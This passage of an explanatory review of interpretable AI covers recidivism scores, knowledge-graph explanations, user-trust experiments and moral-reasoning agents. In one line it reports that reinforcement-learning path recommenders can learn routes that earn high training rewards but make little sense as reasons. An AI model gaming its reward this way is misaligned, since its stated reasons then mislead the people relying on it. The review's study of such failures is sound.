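Catalan prisons use a tool called RisCanvi, which an outside audit had recommended replacing with CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees into a model too complex to read. Singh and Castillo compared both directly with their points scores on 1,881 people released in 2019. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on people who reoffended and its accuracy on people who did not.

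| Model | Balanced accuracy | Reoffenders missed | Others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 55.3% | 84.3% | 5.2% |
| CatBoost | 70.7% | 12.1% | 46.6% |
| Points score | 70.0% | 17.0% | 43.0% |
| Lowest of 78 points scores | 70.6% | 31.1% | 27.8% |

The points score lost less than one percentage point of balanced accuracy. Taking the lowest of the 78 scores spared many people a false alarm but missed more reoffenders. Choosing between those errors is a value judgment that can't be made on accuracy alone. RisCanvi is also a fairly simple weighted formula, and it missed most reoffenders, which is a warning that a simple model can still perform poorly.

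Rudin adds that being able to read a model can improve its accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by interpreting the results to find and correct faults in the data. But reading a model cannot replace testing it. Wang and colleagues found that models trained in one of two states tended to do worse in the other, which reading the rules would not reveal.

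Images, sound and text are harder to handle with simple models. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a short rule about pixels would be neither accurate nor informative. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage here, and propose making them more interpretable. One such network identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat. It adds up the similarities to reach its answer, so the comparisons a person sees are part of the calculation. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks they are based on. But a person still cannot follow how the network computes the similarity between two heads.

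Most of this evidence comes from papers Rudin wrote or co-wrote. Singh and Castillo's study is more independent, although they built their scores with a method she helped to develop. Together these studies make a strong case that a bank or court should try a simple model first, but they don't establish that a simple model will always be good enough.

### Whether people catch the errors they could see

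A readable model helps someone decide when to trust it only if she notices its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that used either two facts about each flat or eight. Some saw how the model calculated its price, and others saw only the result. With two facts, the calculation was

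price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

People who saw this formula were better at predicting the model's prices. On ordinary flats, they followed those prices no more closely than people given the eight-fact model with its workings hidden. Participants would have made smaller errors by accepting the model's prices.

The researchers then showed participants an invented flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives a price of $1,516,000, with more than $1 million of that coming from the bathrooms. People who could see the formula could have noticed the problem, but in the first experiment they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not see it.

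| Experiment | People | What was new | Correction of the inflated price when workings were visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Real New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every flat before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual flats | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

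Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the flat itself. The fourth experiment supports this, because a warning to look at the bedrooms and bathrooms removed the disadvantage. The effect did not appear for every flat. In the first two experiments, the model also overpriced a real one-bedroom flat with two bathrooms, but visible workings made no significant difference to how closely people followed the model on that flat.

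Defenders of readable models can point out that the study's participants were laypeople pricing flats, not loan officers or judges who use a model every day. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and offer a better reply. They could design the misleading flat because they had read the formula and seen how much it added for each bathroom. They say designing it would have been harder with a black box. They also recommend asking people for their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the model's workings until someone asks to see them.

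This reply defends readable models as useful to auditors and applicants rather than to loan officers. An auditor with time to study a formula can work out where it will fail, and a refused applicant can check his own entry. The experiments give little reason to expect that a busy loan officer will catch more errors just because she can see the formula.

### How far readable models reach

The Catalan results show that in 2026 points scores can still compete with more complex methods on prison records. They may suit decisions about values less well. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a donated kidney. For ten of them, some factors mattered only past a threshold or in some other uneven way, which a simple weighted sum cannot capture. A rule list can include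 thresholds, but four participants also changed their opinions during the interview, and no fixed model would have matched their views throughout.

Language models are even harder to make readable, because nobody could follow the whole of such a large calculation. Attempts to do so therefore try to make parts of the model understandable. For text, Rudin and colleagues suggest disentangled neural networks, in which separate parts of the network handle separate concepts. A reader might then see that a part for negation was active when the model processed a sentence, but still be unable to follow everything else that shaped its answer. Rudin and colleagues class such models as only partially interpretable, and they support the claim that interpretable networks keep their accuracy with studies of images, not text.

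## The case for explanations drawn from a knowledge graph

When a model flags a patient for depression, a doctor who asks why may get a list of the words in the patient's notes that raised the score. LIME and SHAP both produce lists like this, and a points score would list items on the patient's form. *Knowledge-intensive Language Understanding for Explainable AI* (Sheth, Gaur and colleagues, 2021) argues that word-level lists are of little or no use to a specialist. Doctors think in terms of symptoms, disorders and treatments, and they check decisions against clinical guidelines. Sheth and colleagues therefore want explanations to use the concepts of the field, stored in a knowledge graph.

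In one example, a system has the hospital summaries, interview transcripts and questionnaires of a patient with major depression. Medical knowledge connects what the patient reported to the concept of insomnia, and a clinical guideline connects insomnia to a recommendation. The doctor can dispute either step, for instance because she thinks the patient sleeps normally or that the guideline doesn't suit him.

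Knowledge graphs can also record where each fact came from. A SHAP value is calculated, so it has no source for the doctor to look up. Celino (2020) argues in *Who is this Explanation for?* that people can judge an output better if they know the original sources of the data behind it. Ibáñez, Kirrane and colleagues (2023) recall in *Trust, Accountability, and Autonomy in Knowledge Graph-based AI for Self-determination* that Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, and his co-author Fischetti imagined an "Oh yeah?" button in browsers that would give reasons for trusting a page. Popular browsers never adopted it, but a graph with a source for every link could give the doctor similar reasons for trusting an output.

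### Triples, ontologies and inference

Each labelled link in a knowledge graph is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "aspirin – inhibits – COX-1". Triples that include the same thing are connected, so a program can follow them from a drug to a protein to a disease.

An ontology defines the kinds of thing in a graph and the relations they can have. Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, give the example of a university. Their ontology contains two general statements: every professor is a researcher with a tenured position, and every researcher is a person with a PhD. The particular facts include that Mike is a professor and that he supervises Bob. From these a program can infer something that nobody entered:

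1. Mike is a professor.
2. Every professor is a researcher, so Mike is a researcher.
3. Every researcher has a PhD, so Mike has a PhD.

Anyone who wonders why the system lists Mike as having a PhD can read these three lines. The ontology also helps catch mistakes. Supervision works in only one direction, so if someone enters that Bob supervises Mike, the program can report a contradiction. The system's conclusions always follow from its premises, but they can be false if a premise is wrong. For example, some professors at real universities don't have PhDs, and the system would list them as having one.

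An ontology can also adjust an explanation to its reader. Confalonieri and Guizzardi imagine a tool that predicts heart attacks. A cardiologist would read that the patient has asymptomatic chest pain, a certain slope on the heart trace, and an 89% risk. A layperson would read that the patient has high blood pressure and a high risk. The tool can give this simpler explanation because the ontology defines high blood pressure as the combination of those two findings.

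The example is only an illustration, but it shows how familiar concepts can make an explanation easier to read and less faithful. Doctors diagnose high blood pressure by measuring it, so the layperson would receive a reason that nobody had checked. The same ontology labels any risk up to 50% as low, but a patient with a 45% risk of a heart attack would want to know the number.

Linking an existing model to an ontology also takes work, because someone has to match the columns of the data to the right concepts. Confalonieri and Guizzardi say there is no standard procedure for this. They describe a program that approximated a loan model with a decision tree and used an ontology to favour general concepts in the tree's questions. People found the resulting trees easier to understand. But such a tree is still a separate approximation of the loan model, so Rudin's objection to explaining black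 boxes applies.

### Whether the path caused the decision

A path through a knowledge graph may have caused a decision, or a program may have found the path afterwards, and the two can look the same on a screen.

When a system decides by following links or applying rules in a knowledge graph, the path it follows is the cause of the decision. In an example from Celino, John loves hard rock, hard rock is a kind of rock, and a web radio station broadcasts rock, so the system recommends the station to John. If the system recommends only what it can reach by such a path, and this is the only path to the station, then deleting any of the three links removes the recommendation. Such a system is an interpretable model, and its path is a faithful explanation.

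Some systems that follow paths are harder to interpret. Liu, in *Path-Level Explainability in Knowledge Graph Recommenders*, describes programs that learn by trial and error which links to follow from a customer to a product. The path accurately records the route, but it doesn't show why a trained network chose it over many others. Liu notes that these programs can also learn routes that earn high rewards in training but make little sense as reasons. Other systems add up the evidence from many paths, so the path shown on the screen may account for only a small part of the score.

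In a different design, another model makes the decision, and the system then searches the graph for a path that fits it. The other model often represents each item as an embedding, a list of numbers learned from the graph, and recommends items whose numbers are similar to the user's. Purificato, Manikandan and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Explainable Interfaces for a Knowledge Graph-Based Recommender System*, built a system of this kind to suggest papers to researchers at a German institute. It calculated how similar each researcher was to each paper by topic, by interests and activities, and by department, then ranked the papers by the average of the three scores. One version of the interface displayed a path of real links from the researcher to the paper, although the ranking came from the averages.

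Some methods tie the path more closely to the model. *Generating and Evaluating Plausible Explanations for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Di Mauro, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied models that predict missing facts, such as that Angela is Marco's sister. An older method listed the training facts that had influenced a prediction most. The list for Angela and Marco included the fact that Charlotte is Colin's sister, which may well have influenced the model, but readers couldn't see what it had to do with Angela. The paper's method, GradPath, considers only chains of facts that connect the two people, such as Angela being Pierre's daughter and Marco being his son.

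GradPath scores each chain by estimating how much it contributed to the prediction. The central part of the score for a chain γ is

*p*(prediction | all facts) − *p*(prediction | all facts except γ)

Similar terms measure how much each fact in the chain makes the next one more likely. Calculating the difference exactly would require retraining the model without each chain, which would take far too much computing, so GradPath estimates it from records of how each fact changed the model during training. Errors in these estimates can build up along a chain. Di Mauro and colleagues accept that they may have lost some faithfulness in exchange for plausibility. For example, Charlotte can never appear in a GradPath explanation of Angela, however much Charlotte influenced the model.

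Language models offer another way to use a graph. Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, built LinkQ, a system in which a language model translates a question into a formal query. If someone asks where the winner of the 2019 men's Wimbledon title was born, the language model looks up the graph's codes for the tournament and the relations it needs, then writes the query. The graph database runs the query and returns a table, which the language model summarises in words.

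Here the query actually produces the table, and a user can click on an entry to see the facts behind it. But the query may not express what the user meant to ask, and the system doesn't ensure that the summary matches the table. Systems that give retrieved facts to a language model and let it answer offer a weaker guarantee, because the model can ignore those facts and use what it learned in training.

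LinkQ wrote correct queries for 77.5% of 120 test questions, compared with 27.5% for GPT-4 without LinkQ's procedure. The graph clearly helped, but LinkQ was still wrong on almost half of the questions that asked for something meeting several conditions at once. Today's language models are much stronger than GPT-4, so these rates are out of date.

### A clear path can be weak evidence

Even a path that caused a decision may be a poor reason for it. Suppose a medical graph contains two facts: drug A inhibits protein P, and protein P plays a part in disease D. A system applies this rule:

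*If a drug inhibits a protein, and the protein plays a part in a disease, then the drug may treat the disease.*

It concludes that A may treat D. Unlike the statement that every professor is a researcher, this rule has many exceptions. Its confidence is the share of cases in which it turns out to be right. With invented numbers, suppose it fits 200 pairs of a drug and a disease for which doctors know the answer, and 60 of those drugs really do treat the disease:

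confidence = 60 / 200 = 0.30

A doctor can follow the path in seconds, and both of its links may be true and come from good journals. The conclusion would still be wrong in seven of ten such cases. If the screen shows the path but not the 0.30, she cannot know this.

Whether 0.30 is too low depends on the decision. It is far too low for prescribing the drug. But if only one in 100 randomly chosen drug-disease pairs were a match, the rule would raise the chance thirtyfold, which could be very useful to a chemist choosing what to test next.

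The relation "plays a part in" is also vague. Some proteins drive a disease and others protect against it, and inhibiting a protective protein could make the patient worse. Suppose 100 of the 200 pairs involve each kind, and 55 of the 60 real treatments inhibit a protein that drives the disease. The rule's confidence is then 0.55 for those proteins and 0.05 for protective ones. A specialist who knows which kind P is can therefore get much more from the path than the average confidence of 0.3 suggests. This supports the argument for using experts' concepts, since a specialist could spot the ambiguity in this relation but could do little with a list of influential words.

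Suppose a program that extracts facts from papers confused P with a similarly named protein, and A doesn't inhibit P. The path looks the same and the system still reports a confidence of 0.30, but the path no longer supports the conclusion. A traceable source helps here if the doctor opens the paper and notices the mistake. In *Trust and Accountability in Knowledge Graph-Based AI for Self Determination*, a seminar report by Domingue, Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), Piero Bonatti points out that both people and AI systems add facts to these graphs, from many sources. He argues that trust in a graph requires reliable contents as well as reliable inferences.

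Suppose instead that A treats D by inhibiting another protein, Q, and nobody has recorded that fact. A system that only follows paths through proteins will not suggest A unless it finds another route, and the doctor sees no sign that anything is missing. A missing warning could be worse, because if the graph has no link between A and liver damage, A looks as safe as a drug that doctors have tested thoroughly. Gaps also distort the confidence, because researchers often don't know the answer for every pair and may count every unrecorded treatment as a failure. If 20 of the 140 failures were really undiscovered treatments, the true confidence would be 80/200, or 0.40.

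**A path chosen after the fact.** Now suppose that a separate model predicts that A treats D, but only because medical papers mention both of them often. A program then looks for a protein that connects the two. If A inhibits 50 proteins, and D has links to 300 of the 20,000 proteins in the graph, the chance of finding at least one shared protein would be about even if the links were random:

1 − (1 − 300/20,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.53

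Longer paths are even easier to find. The doctor can weigh the path by how reliable its rule is, which here means a 30% chance that the drug works. But the path gives her no reason to trust the model, because the model would have made the same prediction without it.

### What people like and what they say they trust

Purificato and colleagues asked 23 researchers at the institute to try two versions of their paper recommender, in random order. One version showed a short sentence, such as "Recommendation based on your research interests and activities", and the path through the graph. The other showed a percentage and a bar chart of the three similarity scores. The researchers preferred the sentence and path and expressed more trust in that version, even though the bar chart showed the numbers that had determined the ranking. Several people from the humanities found the chart hard to understand,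 which probably explains much of the difference.

One of them found it "a little scary" to see how much the system knew, which made this person more critical of its quality. That might be a step towards justified trust, but the study recorded only stated trust and confidence, so we can't tell whether anyone became better at recognising bad recommendations.

*Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (Delarue, Bertrand and Viard, 2024) compared three explanations of a book recommendation. Each of the 66 participants saw a graph, a SHAP chart and a sentence naming similar books from their reading history. The paper calls the sentence "dialogic", although participants could not reply to it. The graph connected books that had readers in common and marked features such as genre with colours.

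Twenty-nine people liked the graph best, and only 13 ranked it last. But with the sentence, participants did better on questions about how the system worked. The questions may have favoured the sentence. One was whether the system had recommended the book because it resembled the participant's earlier choices, and the sentence stated that it had. The study measured preference, understanding, ease of use and curiosity. Participants did not have to decide whether to rely on a recommendation, and a bad book recommendation does little harm.

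*Towards a Deeper Understanding*, by Feustel, Schindler and colleagues, tested whether background knowledge helps people recognise a bad model, in an experiment with stakes closer to those of a real decision. The researchers trained one model on correct data and another on the same data with every answer reversed, so that it tended to approve the people it should have refused. Each of 80 participants used either the correct model or the reversed one, for a loan application and for a diabetes test. A chatbot answered their questions with Shapley values and other explanations, and in one of the two conversations it could also supply background knowledge.

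That knowledge came from trees of arguments, not from a knowledge graph. Each tree began with a claim, for example that savings are relevant to getting credit, and branched into arguments for and against it. Participants then rated their agreement with the model's decisions from 1 to 5.

| Decision and model | Did not ask for background | Asked for background |
|---|---|---|
| Loan, correct model | 3.56 | 3.67 |
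| Loan, reversed model | 3.30 | 4.15 |
| Diabetes, correct model | 3.62 | 4.19 |
| Diabetes, reversed model | 3.13 | 3.12 |

Feustel and colleagues had expected background knowledge to lower agreement with the reversed models. Instead, people who asked for background agreed more with the reversed loan model, and this was the only difference that remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

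The design of the argument trees suggests why. An argument that savings matter supports a model that penalises savings just as well as it supports one that rewards them. The chatbot chose arguments about the right input, but it didn't check whether the model used that input sensibly. It could also fail to answer a question. In a sample conversation, a user asked how the loan's length affected the chance of acceptance and received an argument about its purpose.

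The result is still fragile. Only 13 people asked for background about the reversed loan model, while 27 did not, and those who asked may already have been more likely to agree. Feustel and colleagues also measured only stated agreement and how plausible the decisions seemed. They take the finding as a warning that sound general knowledge can make a bad decision seem credible. That conclusion is reasonable, though the size of the effect remains uncertain.

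### What people accept

Li and colleagues had 14 practitioners think aloud while using LinkQ. All had worked with both knowledge graphs and language models, and eight considered themselves experts on graphs. The researchers deliberately included questions that LinkQ tended to get wrong. They told participants in advance that LinkQ would make mistakes, demonstrated an unexpected result, and put warning icons in the interface.

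Participants often believed wrong answers anyway, and some invented reasons for them. When LinkQ named *Gladiator* as the best picture of 2023, one participant remembered that the film was old but wondered whether its sequel had won. Another asked for security weaknesses in Google Chrome, wrongly got an empty list, and decided that Chrome probably had none because it was so well supported. An empty result can mean that there is nothing to find, that the graph has a gap, or that the query was wrong, and LinkQ didn't make clear which.

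Expertise did not prevent overtrust. Graph experts studied a diagram of the query before running it, and if it matched the query they would have written, they tended to believe the answer. One was certain of the answer before he had seen it. People with little experience of graphs almost never inspected the query. The participants' favourite display was a diagram showing which stage LinkQ had reached in answering the question. Li and colleagues suspect that this diagram encouraged overtrust the most, because it made the process look careful but couldn't show whether the query was right.

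Seven of the 14 used the traceable sources, following links to check answers, for instance by opening Novak Djokovic's entry and then looking up his Wimbledon record. Four accepted answers without checking further. The study is good evidence that informed users can overtrust answers even when they have every opportunity to check them. But Li and colleagues had no comparison group and did not count how many wrong answers people accepted, so the study can't establish whether the diagrams caused the overtrust or how common it is.

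Di Mauro and colleagues measured whether people judged predictions correctly. Participants saw a predicted fact with an explanation and decided whether the prediction was right. About half of the predictions were right.

| Participants and facts | Correct with a list of influential facts | Correct with GradPath |
|---|---|---|
| 23 colleagues with machine learning experience, family relations | 35% | 83% |
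| 105 laypeople, general facts from Wikidata and Wikipedia | 44.7% | 58.0% |

The researchers counted "not sure" as a wrong answer, which is how people could score below 50%. So some of GradPath's advantage may come from people being more willing to answer. No group judged the predictions without an explanation, and 58% is not much better than guessing.

Family relations are also a special case because the rules about them are nearly certain. If Angela and Marco are both Pierre's children, then she is his sister or half-sister, whatever the model calculated. Participants could use the path to check the conclusion and ignore the model. This is a strength of graphs, because a path of true links can be useful even when it doesn't faithfully describe how the model reached its decision. But paths are this useful only when the rule is nearly certain, which the rule about drugs and proteins is not.

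The most direct evidence on reliance comes from showing people language models' arguments as graphs. In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a language model argue for an answer to a puzzle, then displayed the same argument either as text or as a graph, with lines showing which statements supported or opposed others. They used no store of medical or general facts. The researchers chose which answer each argument had to defend, so the arguments did not record how a model had solved the puzzle.

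The 204 participants worked on either verbal logic puzzles or visual pattern puzzles. They answered each of 15 puzzles on their own, read the argument, and could then change their answer. Five of the arguments defended a wrong answer. People could earn a bonus for correct answers, with extra money on two of the puzzles where the argument was wrong, so accepting it could cost them money.

| Change with a graph instead of text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
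|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong argument | 14.4 points less often | No significant difference |
| Rejected a wrong argument and chose the correct answer | 12.7 points more often | 23.3 points less often |
| Rejected a correct argument | No significant difference | 18.6 points more often |

Among the verbal puzzles, the graph helped only with the hard ones, where it reduced overreliance by 19.9 percentage points. The overall share of appropriate decisions on those hard puzzles rose by only 5.7 points, which was not quite statistically significant. A graph of a verbal argument lets people see which step a conclusion depends on, so a bad step is easier to find. In the visual puzzles, people had to keep looking back and forth between the picture and abstract statements about it, and many asked for highlighting on the picture itself.

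People who enjoy demanding thought gained the most protection from wrong arguments. But the graph also made them more likely to reject correct ones, so part of its effect may have been to make them more suspicious in general.

Participants' opinions were almost the reverse of their results. Those who used the graph for verbal puzzles found it less satisfying and harder to use than text, although it helped people catch mistakes. Those who used it for visual puzzles found it more satisfying, engaging and helpful, although it did harm. If Wang and colleagues had asked only which format people liked, they would have recommended text for the verbal puzzles and the graph for the visual ones.

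## The case for AI that gives moral reasons for its decisions

A list of influential inputs or a path through a knowledge graph may tell a doctor what led a system to its decision, but she may still want to know whether the decision was right. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) proposes that AI systems decide by weighing moral principles and then give those principles as their reasons. The proposal joins explainable AI to machine ethics, which tries to make machines behave in morally acceptable ways.

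Baum and colleagues reject the view, held by some researchers, that people can reasonably trust a machine if it behaves well. Machines usually act on incomplete information, so one with excellent principles will sometimes do the wrong thing because it lacks a crucial fact. A bystander who sees only the behaviour can't tell whether missing information or bad principles caused it. They also mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which it mattered whether software had malfunctioned or somebody had designed it to deceive. They conclude that even a machine that behaved as well as possible would be hard to recommend in good conscience if people could not understand its reasons.

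### The hospital robot

Their example is a robot that looks after up to three patients in separate rooms. Moving drains its battery, and once it starts to recharge, it can't stop until the battery is full. Patients can call it for anything from a glass of water to resuscitation. The call doesn't show what the patient needs, because patients who could mark their calls as urgent might always do so. The robot knows only how likely each kind of task is.

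An ordinary program would give each outcome a value and choose the action with the highest expected value. Suppose the robot is beside a patient who needs reviving, and it has enough power to revive the patient but not to reach the charging station afterwards. If other patients are likely to need reviving later, recharging may have the higher expected value, so the robot leaves to recharge. Baum and colleagues expect at least some ethicists to call this wrong. They think even the others would hesitate to build such a robot, because people who saw it leave would not trust it.

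They therefore give the robot explicit principles:

1. If the task is urgent, the robot must answer the call.
2. If the task is minor and answering would leave too little power to get back to the charging station, the robot must recharge.
3. Otherwise, it may do either.

The principles are ranked, so that saving a life can count for more than saving the battery. But they depend on what the patient needs, which the robot doesn't know. It deals with this by building a set of arguments:

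1. For each task that the call might conceal, it finds the principles that would apply and the actions they would permit.
2. It gives each resulting reason a strength, which is the probability of the case multiplied by the importance of the principle. It then adds up the strengths of the reasons for each action.
3. It adds each action's expected value for the robot's ordinary goals and chooses the action with the highest total.

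Suppose, with invented numbers, that the battery is low and there is a 10% chance that the patient needs reviving and a 90% chance that he wants water. The principle about urgent tasks has an importance of 100, and the one about minor tasks has 5.

| | Answer the call | Recharge |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of moral reasons | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 |
| Value for ordinary goals | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **11** | **8.5** |

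The robot answers the call. Its explanation could be that there is a one in ten chance that the patient is dying, and that saving a life matters far more than keeping the battery charged. A nurse with the same probabilities and principles could work out the decision. The explanation is also faithful, because the arguments it reports are the ones that produced the decision. Baum and colleagues leave open how to turn the stored arguments into explanations people would find useful.

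If the chance that the patient needs reviving were only 3%, the moral reasons for answering would have a strength of 3, against 4.85 for recharging. The robot would recharge, and the patient might die. Baum and colleagues concede that their method cannot guarantee the robot will always try to save a life. They say the robot's behaviour may not be verifiably ethical but will always be justifiable, and they want stricter rules for dangerous systems such as autonomous weapons.

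This is a large concession, since the principles were meant to prevent a robot from abandoning a dying patient. But the method adds a way to dispute the decision. A nurse who learns that the robot left because of a 3% estimate can argue that the estimate is too low or that saving a life should have an importance of 1,000.

### An agent that learns its reasons from correction

Baum and colleagues assume that somebody has already chosen the right principles, but moral philosophers disagree about what those are. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes that an agent could instead learn moral reasons case by case from feedback from a "moral judge". Dargasz (2025) built and tested a first version of such an agent in a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*.

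The agent is a simulated robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It may push people off the bridge if it collides with them, and people who fall into the river will drown unless it pulls them out. The robot uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, to learn how to deliver packages, rescue people and avoid pushing them. A separate list of reasons determines which of these it must do. Each reason links a fact to an obligation:

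- If someone is in the water, the robot must rescue them.
- If someone is on the bridge, the robot must not push them off.

If the robot drives past a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to stop, and the robot adds this reason to the list. The judge's feedback also teaches the robot which of two obligations comes first when it can't meet both. In the experiments, the judge was a program with fixed rules, and its feedback taught the robot that rescuing people takes priority.

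Dargasz argues that such an agent deserves trust because it reliably recognises the morally relevant facts and its design makes it act on the obligations that follow from them. These traits correspond to the competence and willingness that make a person trustworthy, although the agent has no motives of its own. People can also inspect its list of reasons and judge whether those reasons are sound, so their trust can rest on knowledge of what the agent will do.

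Dargasz tested the agent in 1,000 runs and compared it with an agent that had learned from rewards alone.

| | Reason-based agent | Agent trained by rewards alone |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs in which someone fell in | 631 | 874 |
| Runs with a successful rescue | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The reason-based agent pushed somebody only in the 44 runs when its two obligations conflicted. The other agent had learned that it could wait for the bridge to clear and still reach the swimmer in time. It had also learned where a person would fall in, and it went there beforehand to wait.

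On these figures, the rewards-only agent behaved better than the agent with reasons. Dargasz replies that the rewards-only agent had learned only the peculiarities of one simulation, and that a real robot would not know where people will fall or how long they can survive. The objection is reasonable, but Dargasz didn't test that agent in a less predictable world, so the experiments don't show that it would do worse there.

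Dargasz tested the reason-based agent in such a world, starting every run with one person in the water and another blocking the bridge. At the lower risk of drowning, the agent made a successful rescue in 761 of 1,000 runs and pushed 456 people off the bridge. At a higher risk, it succeeded in only 413 runs and pushed 450 people off. Its priorities stayed the same because its reasons did not depend on how likely a rescue was to succeed. Anyone who had read the list of reasons could have predicted this and objected before the robot was used on a real bridge.

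But the list doesn't show how the agent carries out its obligations. The judge took not pushing anyone to mean staying off the bridge while somebody was on it. The agent had learned only to avoid the collision, so it still drove onto an occupied bridge. A person could read the reason, agree with it and still be surprised by the agent's behaviour.

Whether the reasons are sound also depends on the judge. Dargasz acknowledges that nobody can settle this conclusively without knowing which moral theory is true, and suggests involving ethicists and using voting or public debate to decide who should have the role. Until then, people can see from the list which reasons the agent acts on, but their trust is justified only if those reasons are good.

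### Scoring right and wrong

*Moral Compass* (Aijaz, Batra and colleagues, 2025) uses many ordinary moral problems instead of one simulated world. The researchers collected 13,576 posts from 28 Reddit forums in which people described a situation and asked whether they had acted rightly or what they should do. A language model recorded features of each post, such as the action, its consequences, the person's intention and the ethical principles that the action upheld or violated, and scored some of these features between −1 and 1. The researchers then converted the data into a Moral Decision Knowledge Graph, from which a program can retrieve, for example, every case in which the harm was no more than moderate.

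To judge an action, the system multiplies its scores for consequences, principles and intention by three weights and adds up the results. A total near zero means that the action is morally grey. The width of this grey area is

threshold = *t* + *s*

where *t* is a default for the field, such as 0.2 for medical ethics, and *s* is the standard deviation of the three weighted scores. The grey area is therefore wider when the considerations disagree. An action is wrong if its total is below minus the threshold and right if its total is above the threshold.

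Aijaz and colleagues apply this to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. They give consequences the most weight.

| | Weight | Letting five die | Sacrificing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Principles | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Intention | 0.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| **Weighted total** | | **−0.59** | **−0.23** |
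| Threshold | | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| **Verdict** | | **Wrong** | **Grey** |

*Moral Compass* prints thresholds of 0.40 and 0.26, which are wrong because their calculation treats intention as negative while the totals treat it as positive. The table gives the corrected figures, which do not change the verdicts. A reader could find this mistake only because every step of the calculation is visible.

She can also see how much the verdict depends on the weights. Suppose she thinks intention matters most and changes the weights to 0.2 for consequences, 0.2 for principles and 0.6 for intention:

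0.2 × (−0.8) + 0.2 × (−0.7) + 0.6 × 1.0 = +0.30

Letting five people die now has a positive score. The threshold rises to about 0.63, so the verdict changes from wrong to grey. The facts of the trolley case are the same, and she can't use the calculation to decide which set of weights is better. Aijaz and colleagues let users choose weights to suit a school of ethics, with advice from experts, but users still have to defend their choice of school.

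The scores also need justification. The two actions differ only in their scores for consequences, so sacrificing one person ranks higher whenever consequences have any weight. The best language model the researchers compared differed from human scorers by 0.2 on average. If the scores for both consequences and principles were 0.2 too harsh, letting five die would total −0.41 with a threshold of 0.43, making it grey even with the original weights. Eight ethicists mostly agreed with the language model's output, but they checked only 32 of more than 13,000 cases.

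In another of the paper's examples, a doctor must let either a friend or an enemy die. Saving the friend scores −0.26, which counts as grey, but saving the enemy scores −0.64, which counts as wrong. Most people would expect medical ethics to treat the two patients alike. The figures show that the whole gap comes from intention, which scores +0.6 for saving the friend and −0.8 for saving the enemy, so a reader who thinks this is backwards can see that the intention score is the one to challenge.

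A machine could also justify its decisions by precedent, as courts often do. *Bridging Ethics and AI* (Aijaz, 2024) describes a program that looks up the ten stored cases whose text is most similar to the new one. If prescribing an addictive painkiller was labeled unethical in six of them, the program reaches the same conclusion and cites those six as its reason. A doctor can read them and point out a difference that matters, for instance that her patient is dying and addiction is no longer a concern. But cases with similar wording can differ morally, and a program that matches text may overlook the one fact that should decide the case.

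### What simple moral models leave out

Aijaz and colleagues hope that systems like theirs will help with court judgments, bank loans and the distribution of life-saving resources. Keswani and colleagues studied how people reason about the last of these by interviewing 20 participants about kidney donation. Most said that giving weights to different factors resembled their own thinking, but they could say only which factors mattered more, not by how much. The exact weights that a score requires may therefore not exist in the minds of the people it is supposed to represent.

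The importance of one factor also depended on others. Some participants thought a patient's dependants should count only if they were young. One gave more weight to time on the waiting list when the patients were similar in other ways. A sum with fixed weights can't represent either pattern, although a more complicated formula could.

People also valued the same factor for different reasons. Some favoured patients who had waited longest because they were in the most danger, some because they had suffered longest, and others because it was their turn. All these people would be scored as agreeing, even though they would disagree about a patient who had waited a long time but was in little danger. A patient also couldn't tell from the weight for waiting time which reason lay behind it. Participants differed in the same way over past drinking. Some saw it as a sign of whether the patient would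 look after the new kidney, while others thought patients should answer for what they had done.

Six participants were unsure of their judgments, and some said more information about the patients might change their minds. Keswani and colleagues point out that people usually justify decisions to one another in conversation, where they can respond to objections. A fixed score stays the same however good the objection is. One participant worried that AI systems "don't think like me" and might rank priorities differently. Twenty interviews can't establish how common these views are, but they do show that a score can be easy to read and still misrepresent how people reach moral decisions.

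### Explaining a decision and justifying it

An explanation of a decision identifies what caused it, while a justification gives good reasons for it. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode. The postcode explains the refusal but doesn't justify it. If the applicant's debts are also high enough to entitle the bank to refuse, they justify the refusal even though they didn't cause it.

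Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020) argue in *Reasonable Machines* that justification matters most for trust. They compare an opaque model to human intuition. According to many psychologists, people often act on intuition first and find their reasons afterwards. Society accepts this if the action and the reasons meet its moral and legal standards. Benzmüller and Lomfeld therefore want to attach an "ethico-legal governor" to opaque systems. The governor would search a formal version of the relevant laws and moral rules for reasons that support the model's proposed decision. This wouldn't require knowing how the model works.

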